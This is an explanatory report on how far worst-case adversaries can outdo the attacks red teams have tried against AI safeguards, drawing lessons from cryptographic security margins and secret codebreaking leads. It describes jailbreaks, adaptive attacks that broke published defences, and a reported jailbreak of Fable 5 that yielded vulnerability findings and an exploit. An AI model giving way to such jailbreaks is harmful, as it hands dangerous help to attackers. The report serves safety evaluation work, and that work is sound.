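# Estimating the gap between the best known attacks and worst-case adversaries in AI safety claims

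## What separates the best known attack from the worst-case adversary?

Adversarial robustness is a computer system's ability to keep working as intended while someone tries to make it misbehave. An attacker targeting a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, may want instructions for a weapon or help breaking into a network. Developers attack their own models before release, and when the attacks fail they report that the model is robust. But these tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought of and had time to run. Another attacker may do better, and it is hard to know how much better because the stronger attack may be one nobody has seen yet.

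### Basic terms

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes system safeguards, which block harmful behaviour for people who already have access; access safeguards, which keep dangerous people out; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two working over time. The US developer Anthropic, for example, trains its models to refuse, adds classifiers (small AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls who gets access and monitors use afterwards. An input that gets past these safeguards is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

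A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model. Of these, knowledge usually varies most. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs.

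The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets, such as forbidden requests, on which an attack succeeds. ASR@N is the share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Both rates depend on the threat model and on what counts as success. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing them across threat models. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily it becomes a working attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On that scale, a jailbreak that led a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum,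 an industry body, has since proposed its own rating system.

Attack cost is the money, time or computation an attacker needs to reach a stated level of success. The research organisation FAR.AI uses it to rank models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of four leading models were broken for under $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks.

A red team is a group of people hired, or programs used, to attack a system so that its owner learns its weaknesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that every test method carries an assumption about the attacker it stands in for, so it matters a good deal who is on the red team. Red-team results are often included in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards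 Against Misuse* (2025) presents them as curves showing how much effort each red teamer needs to get past the safeguards.

### The gap as a formula

Fix a threat model and a budget B. Let A(B) be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows and that cost no more than B, and let s(a) be the success rate of attack a. An "attack" here is a whole strategy, including one that switches methods when the first method fails. The worst-case adversary's success rate is

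W(B) = the maximum of s(a) over all attacks a in A(B).

Testers try a much smaller set, K(B), and so learn at best

M(B) = the maximum of s(a) over all attacks a in K(B).

Every attack in K(B) also belongs to A(B), so M(B) can never exceed W(B), and the gap is W(B) − M(B). Further testing can raise M(B) or leave it unchanged, but it doesn't change W(B). This holds for true success rates, but a measured rate can be too high because of sampling noise or bad grading. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many automated graders count any answer short of a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. Better grading and larger samples reduce these errors but don't account for attacks missing from K(B).

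The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing pixels slightly. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) defined true adversarial risk as the average, over images, of the worst error that any permitted change can cause. In practice, researchers report the error that one particular attack causes, which tends to underestimate this risk. Uesato and colleagues called the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. On a standard set of small images, a defence called PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy under the attacks in its original evaluation, compared with 47% for a rival method, adversarial training. Stronger attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to below 10% but left adversarial training at about 47%, so the original evaluation had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.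 These results give only a lower bound on obscurity, because another attack could cause more errors.

One can also define the gap as a factor, the lowest known cost of reaching a given success rate divided by the lowest true cost. Suppose a company called Larch has a chatbot that must refuse 100 kinds of dangerous chemistry request. If the cheapest method its red team knows for getting half of them answered costs $10,000, and the cheapest method that exists costs $1,000, the gap factor is 10. Carlini and colleagues give a matching pair of definitions for images, based on either the worst error within a fixed limit on pixel changes or the smallest change that causes an error.

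The two versions describe the same curve of success against spending, but they can leave different impressions. A cost factor of 10 may separate a success rate of 2% from one of 90% where the curve is steep, but it barely changes the success rate where the curve is flat. If no attack the testers tried reaches the stated level, they know only that the cost is more than they spent, so the factor has no numerator.

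Testers can get a decent estimate of average behaviour from a few hundred random inputs, but they can't estimate W(B) this way. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, as Carlini and colleagues calculate, whereas an attacker searches for the failure deliberately. Even when testers use attacks, they usually report an average over the targets. A score of 90% doesn't show how little effort the easiest targets need, a point that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes about standard robustness tests.

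The problem is harder for language models. For images, researchers could write down the set A(B), for instance as every change of up to a certain size to each pixel. For language models, they almost always let the attacker type anything, and Rando and colleagues observed in 2025 that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated search did. W(B) is then a maximum over a set that nobody can list, and no known search procedure reliably finds inputs close to that maximum.

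### Why failed attacks are weaker evidence

A single working attack proves that W(B) is at least as high as that attack's success rate, but a failed attack rules out only itself, and the number of possible attacks is unknown. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

Attacks also fail for reasons that have little to do with the strength of the defence. Some defences against image attacks only hid the signal that a popular attack method followed, and left the weaknesses in place. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a test would have found a weakness if there were one. The original tests of many language model defences missed weaknesses that were there. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes breaking twelve such defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded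 more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero for the majority.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the asymmetry between finding a harmful answer and finding none. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of test prompts, and a tester wants to know which. A clean run of 520 prompts, with no harmful answers, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. One harmful answer in the 520 multiplies them by 1.54. The difference is much larger when the tester wants to know whether anyone can get a certain output from the model at all. One reproduced example nearly settles that question, while a clean run barely changes the odds.

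The asymmetry does not always hold. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run cuts the odds of the higher rate about fourteenfold, because a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred would very probably have failed at least once in 520. The weight of a failed attack as evidence depends on how the attack's chance of success against a weak model compares with its chance against a strong one. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is weak ninefold, by Kaur's formula. If the campaign breaks 90% of weak models and 85% of strong ones, even five separate failures cut those odds less than ninefold.

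To learn the first of these rates, a developer needs a positive control, which means running the same red team against a model already known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. A hundred prompts from one expert, each shaped by the reply to the last, make up one trial, and counting them as a hundred trials makes the evidence look far stronger than it is. Even a careful positive control shows only that a red team can find weaknesses like the one in the control, and nobody can build a control for a kind of weakness that nobody has imagined.

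### Four sources of the gap

Larch's red team of ten contractors spent two weeks working through the public chat window. With one try per request, their best cheap method got answers to 2 of the 100 forbidden requests. A real attacker might do better in four ways, each of which needs a different kind of estimate.

The simplest way for an adversary to improve on the best known attack is to make more attempts with the same method. If every request had an independent 2% chance of getting through on each try, about 87 of 100 requests would get through within 100 tries each. If instead two requests always get through and the other 98 never do, 100 tries would still get only two through. Larch's single-try result is consistent with both cases. Repeating the attempts on the same requests would distinguish between them, so Larch can estimate this part of the gap from its own data, within the limits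 of extrapolation.

A more capable attacker could get better results from the same chat access and published techniques, either through experience or by using a stronger AI model to write the prompts. Estimating this part of the gap requires comparing attackers of clearly different strength to see how success rises with ability. Results from ten contractors with similar backgrounds provide very little evidence about that relationship.

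An attacker can also benefit from more access or knowledge. A former employee who kept a copy of Larch's output filter can practise on it at home without risking an account ban. Larch can measure the effect fairly directly by giving its red team the filter too. Carlini and colleagues would recommend this, because their guiding rule, borrowed from cryptography, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. If Larch's threat model excludes insiders, the former employee's success falls outside the gap and, by the usual convention, does not count as a break of the defence. But the harm is just as real, and the mistake was to leave a plausible attacker out of the threat model.

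The remaining difference is that someone may find a new method. Four months after release, a student publishes an attack that nobody had listed, and it gets half the requests answered for $1,000. The student had no unusual skill, no inside knowledge and a smaller budget than the red team. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes an attacker's capability by knowledge, constraints and computational effort, but a new method can change the outcome while all three stay fixed. Larch's test data provide almost no evidence about new methods, so an estimate has to draw on something else, such as the rate at which people have found them against similar systems, or a proof that limits what any attack could do.

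Time affects all four. Larch made its claim on release day, and the claim has to hold for as long as people use the model. Under the formal definition, the student's discovery doesn't change W(B), because the trick would have worked from the start. It does raise M(B), publicly and after the model is already in use. W(B) can also rise even if the model doesn't change, if $1,000 comes to buy more computing power or a better AI assistant. AISI recommends that developers reassess safeguards regularly, since safeguards that are adequate at deployment may become inadequate as new jailbreaks appear. A claim meant to last two weeks needs a much smaller allowance for undiscovered methods than one meant to last a year.

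### Where the gap matters most

The gap is nearly irrelevant for a weak model. If a chatbot knows nothing useful about toxic chemistry, even a perfect jailbreak won't extract anything useful about it. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), uses tests of dangerous capability to show whether a model needs protective measures, and red teaming to show whether those measures suffice. Once a model has the capability, the argument for its safety rests on red teaming, and any error in estimating W(B) carries directly into the estimate of risk. Safeguards therefore become "a crucial component" of safe deployment as models improve, according to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

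Some current products depend unusually heavily on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

The best known attack can change quickly, as it did in June 2026 for an earlier version, Fable 5. Before the launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop and keep all others narrow. Within days of the release, US officials received reports that researchers at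 Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken the model, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. The controls ended on June 30 and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The seriousness of the jailbreak remains in dispute. Anthropic described it as narrow and said the flaws it exposed were minor ones that other public models could also find. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The implied success rate of under 1% is for one attack that the defenders had already studied, so it is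 a figure for M(B) and does not give an upper bound on W(B).

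## How does cryptography leave room for attacks nobody has found?

Cryptographers, like people who test AI safeguards, rely on the failure of known attacks, because for nearly every cipher in use, nobody can prove that no practical attack exists. When engineers need to keep records secret for thirty years, they choose a cipher that the best known attack is far from breaking, so attacks can improve considerably before the records are at risk. The security margin is the gap between what the best known attack can do and what would break the cipher.

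### Bits of security

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in basic operations, such as one trial decryption. A system has b bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^b operations, so each additional bit doubles the work. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the traffic on the web, and its AES-128 version uses a 128-bit secret key. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

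The security figure is based on the best known attack, so it can overstate the true security but never understate it. If a better attack exists, the shortfall in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the gap factor. Larch's chatbot had a shortfall of 3.3 bits because the cheapest known attack cost ten times as much as the cheapest possible one. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger found a way to recover an AES-128 key in about 2^126.1 operations, so the cipher had been at least 1.9 bits weaker than its label since its design in 1998. The discovery did no harm because 2^126 operations are still too many for anyone to carry out.

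### Spare rounds

AES scrambles a message by repeating nearly the same step, called a round. AES-128 has ten rounds. Attackers practise on versions with fewer rounds, and the number of rounds they can break measures their progress long before the full cipher is at risk. When Daemen and Rijmen designed the cipher, they knew of attacks on six rounds and added four more as a margin.

Attacks reached a seventh round in 2000. Derbez, Fouque and Jean (2013) brought the complexity of a seven-round attack below 2^100 in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, and seven was still the record in 2019. The margin therefore shrank from four rounds to three within about two years and then held for nearly two decades. The 2011 attack covers all ten rounds, but it is a slightly faster way of trying every key, so cryptographers don't usually count it against the round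 margin. No theorem guarantees that the last three rounds will hold, and cryptographers trust them because many capable people have failed to get past the seventh.

### Longer keys

RSA, a system for encryption and digital signatures, publishes the product of two large prime numbers and keeps the primes secret. Anyone who factors the product can work out the private key. The best public method for large numbers, the number field sieve, is far faster than trying every possible factor. Leaving out smaller terms, its cost for a number N grows as

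L(N) = exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The time the best known attack on RSA takes grows much more slowly with key length than the time needed to search through all keys, so RSA needs long keys. A 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about 112 bits of security.

Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, worked out how long a key must be to stay safe until a given year. They took as their benchmark an older cipher, DES, which had a 56-bit key and which they judged adequate for commercial use until 1982. They then assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For a cipher like AES, the bits needed in year y are

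b(y) = 56 + (2/3)(y − 1982) + (1/10)(y − 1982),

which comes to 90 bits for 2026. The formula has no term for better attacks.

For RSA they added one. They assumed that new mathematics and better algorithms would halve the work of factoring every 18 months, roughly the average pace they saw between 1970 and 1999. Their reference point was a 512-bit number that a team had factored in 1999 with about 10,000 MIPS-years of computing (a MIPS-year is a year's work at a million instructions per second). They rated breaking DES at 500,000 MIPS-years, or 50 times as much. By 2026, cheaper computing and bigger budgets multiply the work an attacker can afford by 2^33.7, and 27 years of assumed progress make that work go 2^18 times further. The key must therefore be

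50 × 2^33.7 × 2^18 ≈ 2^57.4

times as hard to factor as the 512-bit number. Solving the sieve formula for that ratio gives a key of about 2,240 bits.

Without the factor of 2^18, the same calculation gives about 1,530 bits, so some 700 bits of the key are an allowance for discoveries nobody had made when Lenstra and Verheul wrote. By their standard, a 2,048-bit key was long enough through 2022. "Long enough" means as safe as DES was in 1982, so a key that falls below the standard isn't necessarily breakable.

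The weak point is the assumed rate of progress in attacks. Lenstra and Verheul recognised this for elliptic-curve systems, which had a shorter history, and printed two columns of key sizes, one assuming continued progress and one assuming none. For factoring, published progress has so far been well below what they allowed for. The number field sieve dates from around 1990, and the growth rate of its running time hasn't changed. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast factoring method. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), a likely source was a set of AI-generated papers from Google, which proved the speed of the existing sieve without unproven assumptions and did not change the basis for recommended key lengths.

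### How attacks on SHA-1 improved

A hash function reduces any file to a short fingerprint, which software can use to check that nobody has altered the file. The check is unsafe if an attacker can make a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-1, which the US standards agency NIST published in 1995, produces 160-bit fingerprints. Any n files form about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−160, so an attacker who hashes about 2^80 files can expect a collision. This attack works on any 160-bit hash function, however well designed.

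For ten years nobody published a better attack on the full SHA-1 function. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) then reduced the computation required about 2,000-fold in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, and Wang announced a further improvement with other colleagues that August. Stevens refined the estimate of the computation required in 2013 and, with another team, produced the first actual collision in 2017. Leurent and Peyrin (2020) reduced the computation again in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*.

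| Date | Result | Operations for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Generic attack only | 2^80 |
| February 2005 | Wang, Yin and Yu | 2^69 |
| August 2005 | Wang and other colleagues | 2^63 |
| 2013 | Stevens (estimate) | 2^61 |
| February 2017 | Stevens and colleagues (actual collision) | 2^63.1 |
| January 2020 | Leurent and Peyrin | 2^61.2 |

Averaged over the 25 years, the work halved every 16 months, close to the 18 months that Lenstra and Verheul had assumed for factoring. But seventeen of the nineteen halvings came in a six-month period in 2005. A forecast based on the first ten years would have predicted no progress, and one based on 2005 alone would have predicted that finding collisions would take no work by 2007.

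Cheaper hardware lowered the price more evenly. In 2012 the engineer Jesse Walker estimated that a collision would cost $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Leurent and Peyrin put the cost at $11,000 in January 2020, so Walker's forecast was several times too high even though the attack had barely changed. Users still had twelve years between the first theoretical break and the first real collision, which was enough time to move to another hash function, though many moved late.

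### Too much margin, or the wrong kind

Aumasson (2019) argues in *Too Much Crypto* that designers leave more room for undiscovered attacks than they need. Aumasson reviews two decades of attacks and finds that progress against well-studied ciphers soon slows down, and that many published attacks would take more operations than anyone will ever perform. Aumasson would cut AES-128 from ten rounds to nine, the hash function SHA-3 from 24 to ten, and the cipher ChaCha20 from 20 to eight, which would make ChaCha about 2.5 times as fast. The best attack on ChaCha had reached seven rounds, so the shortened cipher would have a margin of one round. Aumasson considers that enough because even the seven-round attack requires far too much computation to carry out.

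However, the evidence comes from ciphers that have survived years of scrutiny, and a new design has no such record. SIKE was a method for agreeing on secret keys, designed to withstand quantum computers. Its security relied on a problem that cryptographers had studied since 2011. In July 2022, NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Later that month, Castryck and Decru published an attack, based on a theorem from 1997, that broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core.

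Longer keys did little to protect SIKE. Its largest version was supposed to be as hard to break as AES with a 256-bit key, or about 2^128 times harder than the smallest version. The attack broke it in about 21 hours, only about 20 times as long as the smallest version took.

The SIKE break doesn't refute Aumasson's argument, which concerns ciphers like AES that mix bits thoroughly and, unlike SIKE, have little algebraic structure to exploit. But it does show that some attacks arrive all at once, whereas extra length or extra rounds protect against attacks that improve gradually. Engineers guard against sudden breaks by combining two unrelated systems so that an attacker must break both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in 2019, they paired it with an established elliptic-curve method, which still protected the traffic after SIKE was broken.

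### The attacks of 2026

In 1991, a company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers and challenged the public to factor them. A team factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, had expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250, according to *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* (Hall). RSA-260 raised the record by 33 bits after six years. Sixteen days later, the factoring of RSA-896 raised it by another 34 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) describes factoring that number with Claude.

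Neither result needed new mathematics. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the RSA-896 run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. GPUs and AI agents also helped with RSA-260, kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) classes the year's records as "faster engineering" and estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard to factor as RSA-896, which matches the ratio from the sieve formula. At that ratio, the longer key would take about a trillion GPU-years. The gap is about 35 bits, and a tenfold improvement in the software would remove 3.3 of them.

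These figures apply only to attacks that factor the key. In describing a signature system related to RSA, Bernstein gave the margin as the gap between the largest public factorisation, then under 600 bits, and the system's keys of more than 1,536 bits. Bernstein had also proved that anyone could turn a generic attack, one that works whatever hash functions the system uses, into a factoring method of comparable speed. Such a proof, called a reduction, lets designers rely on the long history of factoring research when they judge a newer system. But this one covers only generic attacks, and Bernstein acknowledged that a faster attack of another kind might exist.

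In September 2026, a team demonstrated an attack on RSA that doesn't require factoring. The attacker collects a very large number of signatures from the key's owner and combines them to forge a signature on something the owner never signed. According to Schneier's *New Attack Against RSA* (2026), the idea dates from 2007 but had not been implemented before. Forging signatures for a 1,024-bit key took 1,380 core-years over five months. The attack doesn't reveal the private key, and it works only on signatures without padding (the extra formatting that most real systems add), so few users were exposed. But it is somewhat faster than factoring, and TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* reported that it lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses.

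Within weeks, in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made the forgery more efficient and also found a more efficient way to factor 1,024-bit keys, according to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that computation fell 3.5-fold and that a single forgery took four billion requests. An idea had been in the literature for 19 years before anyone turned it into a working attack. The best attack known on paper can be much stronger than the best one anyone has built, and a margin has to allow for the one on paper.

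HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, lost far more of its security margin, even after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Halving the strength of a 128-bit design removes 64 bits, which would take 96 years at Lenstra and Verheul's rate of one bit every 18 months.

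The lattice results of November 2026 are harder to interpret. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several systems meant to resist quantum computers rely on the difficulty of finding short distances in it. NIST's standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure to run faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM. The most practical attacks ignore the extra structure, but Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits it.

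The algorithm's advantage is asymptotic, meaning it appears as the problem grows very large. For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the cost grows as n^(O(log n)), or 2^(c(log₂ n)²) for some constant c. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent by 27%, from 64c to 81c. For an attack whose exponent is proportional to n, the exponent would double. Designers who planned to rely on a larger n would therefore gain much less security than they had thought.

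The new attack is useless at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, used AI models to help optimise it and estimate how many operations it needs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2^1000 quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are already out of reach. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding components, so the speed-up doesn't apply directly to the way they scale. The panel nevertheless expects improvements soon and can't tell whether they will matter at real sizes. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that Anthropic told the public the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

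CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, to combine systems based on different mathematics, and to build software that lets them replace a broken system quickly. Only the first measure enlarges the margin, while the other two limit the damage if the margin turns out to be illusory.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counted this and new theoretical results in favour of those systems, taken together, as "meaningful evidence" for their security. The success against structured lattices was a rough positive control.

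### Do the same conditions hold for AI safeguards?

Security margins work in cryptography because the effort an attack requires can be expressed as roughly a single number, designers can raise that number steeply with little burden on users, and experts publish their attacks. AI safeguards meet each of these conditions only partly, if at all.

Anyone can check a claimed factorisation with one division, and an operation is the same amount of work whoever performs it. Even in cryptography, though, the number of operations doesn't fully measure how hard an attack is. The RSA forgery needs billions of signatures as well as computing time, and a quantum operation takes far more resources than a classical one. Difficulty is harder to measure for AI systems, because the effort a jailbreak takes depends on the attacker's skill, how many accounts the attacker can sacrifice, the request, and how good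 an answer counts as success. FAR.AI's dollar prices for breaking models are probably the closest equivalent to bits of security, but they hold only for the attackers and requests in its tests.

A small effort also achieves much more against a chatbot than against a cipher. An attacker who can test 2^80 keys out of 2^128 has one chance in 2^48 of finding the right one, or about one in 280 trillion. Larch's red team got answers to 2% of the forbidden requests with a single try each. A safety case therefore has to account for attackers who can do only a small fraction of the work a full attack requires, whom cryptographers can ignore.

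The second condition is the furthest from being met. Moving from a 2,048-bit to a 3,072-bit RSA key makes factoring nearly four million times as hard by the sieve formula, while signing takes three or four times as long. Matishak and Martin report that US officials suggested keys of this length in December 2026 as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to the new standards. Suppose instead that Larch adds six filters, each of which lets through one attack in ten and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests. If the filters fail independently, together they make an attack a million times as hard and block about 6% of legitimate requests. That would be acceptable for dangerous chemistry, but the filters are very unlikely to fail independently. Filters trained on similar examples tend to share blind spots, and an attacker who finds one may get past all six.

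Computing time is a more promising candidate for a setting that defenders can increase to make attacks harder. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning models more time to think before answering. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as thinking time grew. There were important exceptions, and the result covers only the attacks they tested. SIKE's designers could also make every attack they knew harder by increasing a setting, but SIKE was broken by an attack they didn't know.

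Larch could borrow the idea of reduced rounds more directly. Its red team could attack the chatbot with one safeguard switched off, then with two off, and record how much effort it takes to break each version. If the effort kept falling from one campaign to the next, Larch would have a warning before the complete system failed. But AES repeats nearly the same round ten times, whereas refusal training, an output filter and an account ban work very differently, so breaking two of them gives little evidence of how long the third will hold.

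The third condition depends partly on the others. The margin lets a cryptographer publish an attack that takes 2^100 operations without endangering anybody. A working jailbreak is usable on the day it appears, so developers have good reason to keep the details private. Outside experts then see less of the record and can't build on each other's attacks as the SHA-1 researchers did. They also have less time to study each model. AES has been a fixed target for more than 25 years, and HAWK had two years of review before its weakness became known. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November.

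Cryptography no longer fully meets this condition. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement in December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the companies withheld their methods. Reports of failed attacks are much safer to share than reports of successful ones. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. AI developers could publish the same information about their own red-team campaigns, with enough detail for outsiders to judge the effort but not enough to carry out an attack.

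## How far ahead of public knowledge have secret attackers been?

Cryptographers set their security margins against the best published attack, but spies and criminals have good reason not to publish theirs. Some secret attacks became public years later, and these cases give a rough idea of how much weaker the best known attack was at the time. An attacker's lead is the time between when they first have an attack and when the public learns of the same attack. During that time, the gap is at least the difference between what the secret attack can achieve and what the best public attack can.

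### Codebreaking agencies

The longest well-documented lead concerns DES, the 56-bit cipher that Lenstra and Verheul used as their benchmark. IBM designed it in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. For years, critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, which replace small groups of bits with others.

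In 1990 Biham and Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a general method of attacking ciphers. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and tracks how the difference changes through the cipher's rounds. Some output differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. DES resisted the method surprisingly well, and small changes to its tables made it much weaker.

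Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, reported in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the designers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the cipher's substitution tables to withstand it. They kept the method secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have given other countries a powerful technique. Academic researchers first published it in 1990, so the lead was at least 16 years, and longer if the NSA already had the method when IBM found it.

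The value of that lead depended on the target. Biham and Shamir's best attack on the full DES needs about 2^47 chosen messages, while searching through the keys takes an average of 2^55 trials. This eight-bit saving is only theoretical, because hardly any attacker could get that many messages encrypted. FEAL-8, a Japanese cipher of the late 1980s, had a 64-bit key, longer than DES's, but its designers didn't know about differential cryptanalysis. In 1990 Gilbert and Chassé published a closely related attack on it that needs about 10,000 pairs of chosen messages. Anyone who had known differential cryptanalysis since 1974 could probably have broken FEAL-8 as soon as it appeared.

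The designers of DES weren't ahead on everything. In 1993 Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, which breaks DES with about 2^43 known messages, and the DES tables are not especially strong against it. Either the NSA didn't know of this method in the 1970s or it chose not to tell IBM.

The NSA probably had a shorter lead in the case of the hash function SHA-0, which NIST published in 1993. Two years later NIST issued SHA-1, which adds a single bit rotation to one part of the calculation. The NSA said only that the change corrected a flaw. In 1998 Chabaud and Joux published an attack that finds SHA-0 collisions in about 2^61 operations, instead of the generic 2^80, but does not work on SHA-1. If this was the flaw the NSA had in mind, the agency was at least three years ahead.

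The makers of Flame, an espionage program, used a secret method in the field. Security researchers found Flame on computers in the Middle East in May 2012. It spread by posing as a Windows update, using a Microsoft certificate that its makers had forged with a collision in MD5, an older hash function. Stevens examined the certificate and found traces of a collision method that nobody had published. The forgery dates from early 2010, so the method stayed secret for at least two years.

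But Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger had published an attack of the same general type in 2007, and in December 2008 they and others had used one to create a fake certificate authority. Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed much of Flame's method in 2015, and their estimates don't suggest that it took much less computation than the published attacks. Flame's makers probably gained more from noticing that one Microsoft service still relied on MD5 than from their private mathematics.

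### Software flaws

The codebreaking cases are too few to give a meaningful average, but software flaws are much more numerous. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, draws on a private collection of these flaws. The collection held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, of which 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The median time from finding a flaw to building a working exploit was 22 days.

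The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after its private discovery. A quarter became public within about 18 months and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, according to a summary by the blogger Durusau. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted how long it would stay secret. They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year. That estimate seems inconsistent with a quarter becoming public within 18 months. In slides for the Black Hat conference, Ablon cautioned that the rate depends heavily on the time interval examined.

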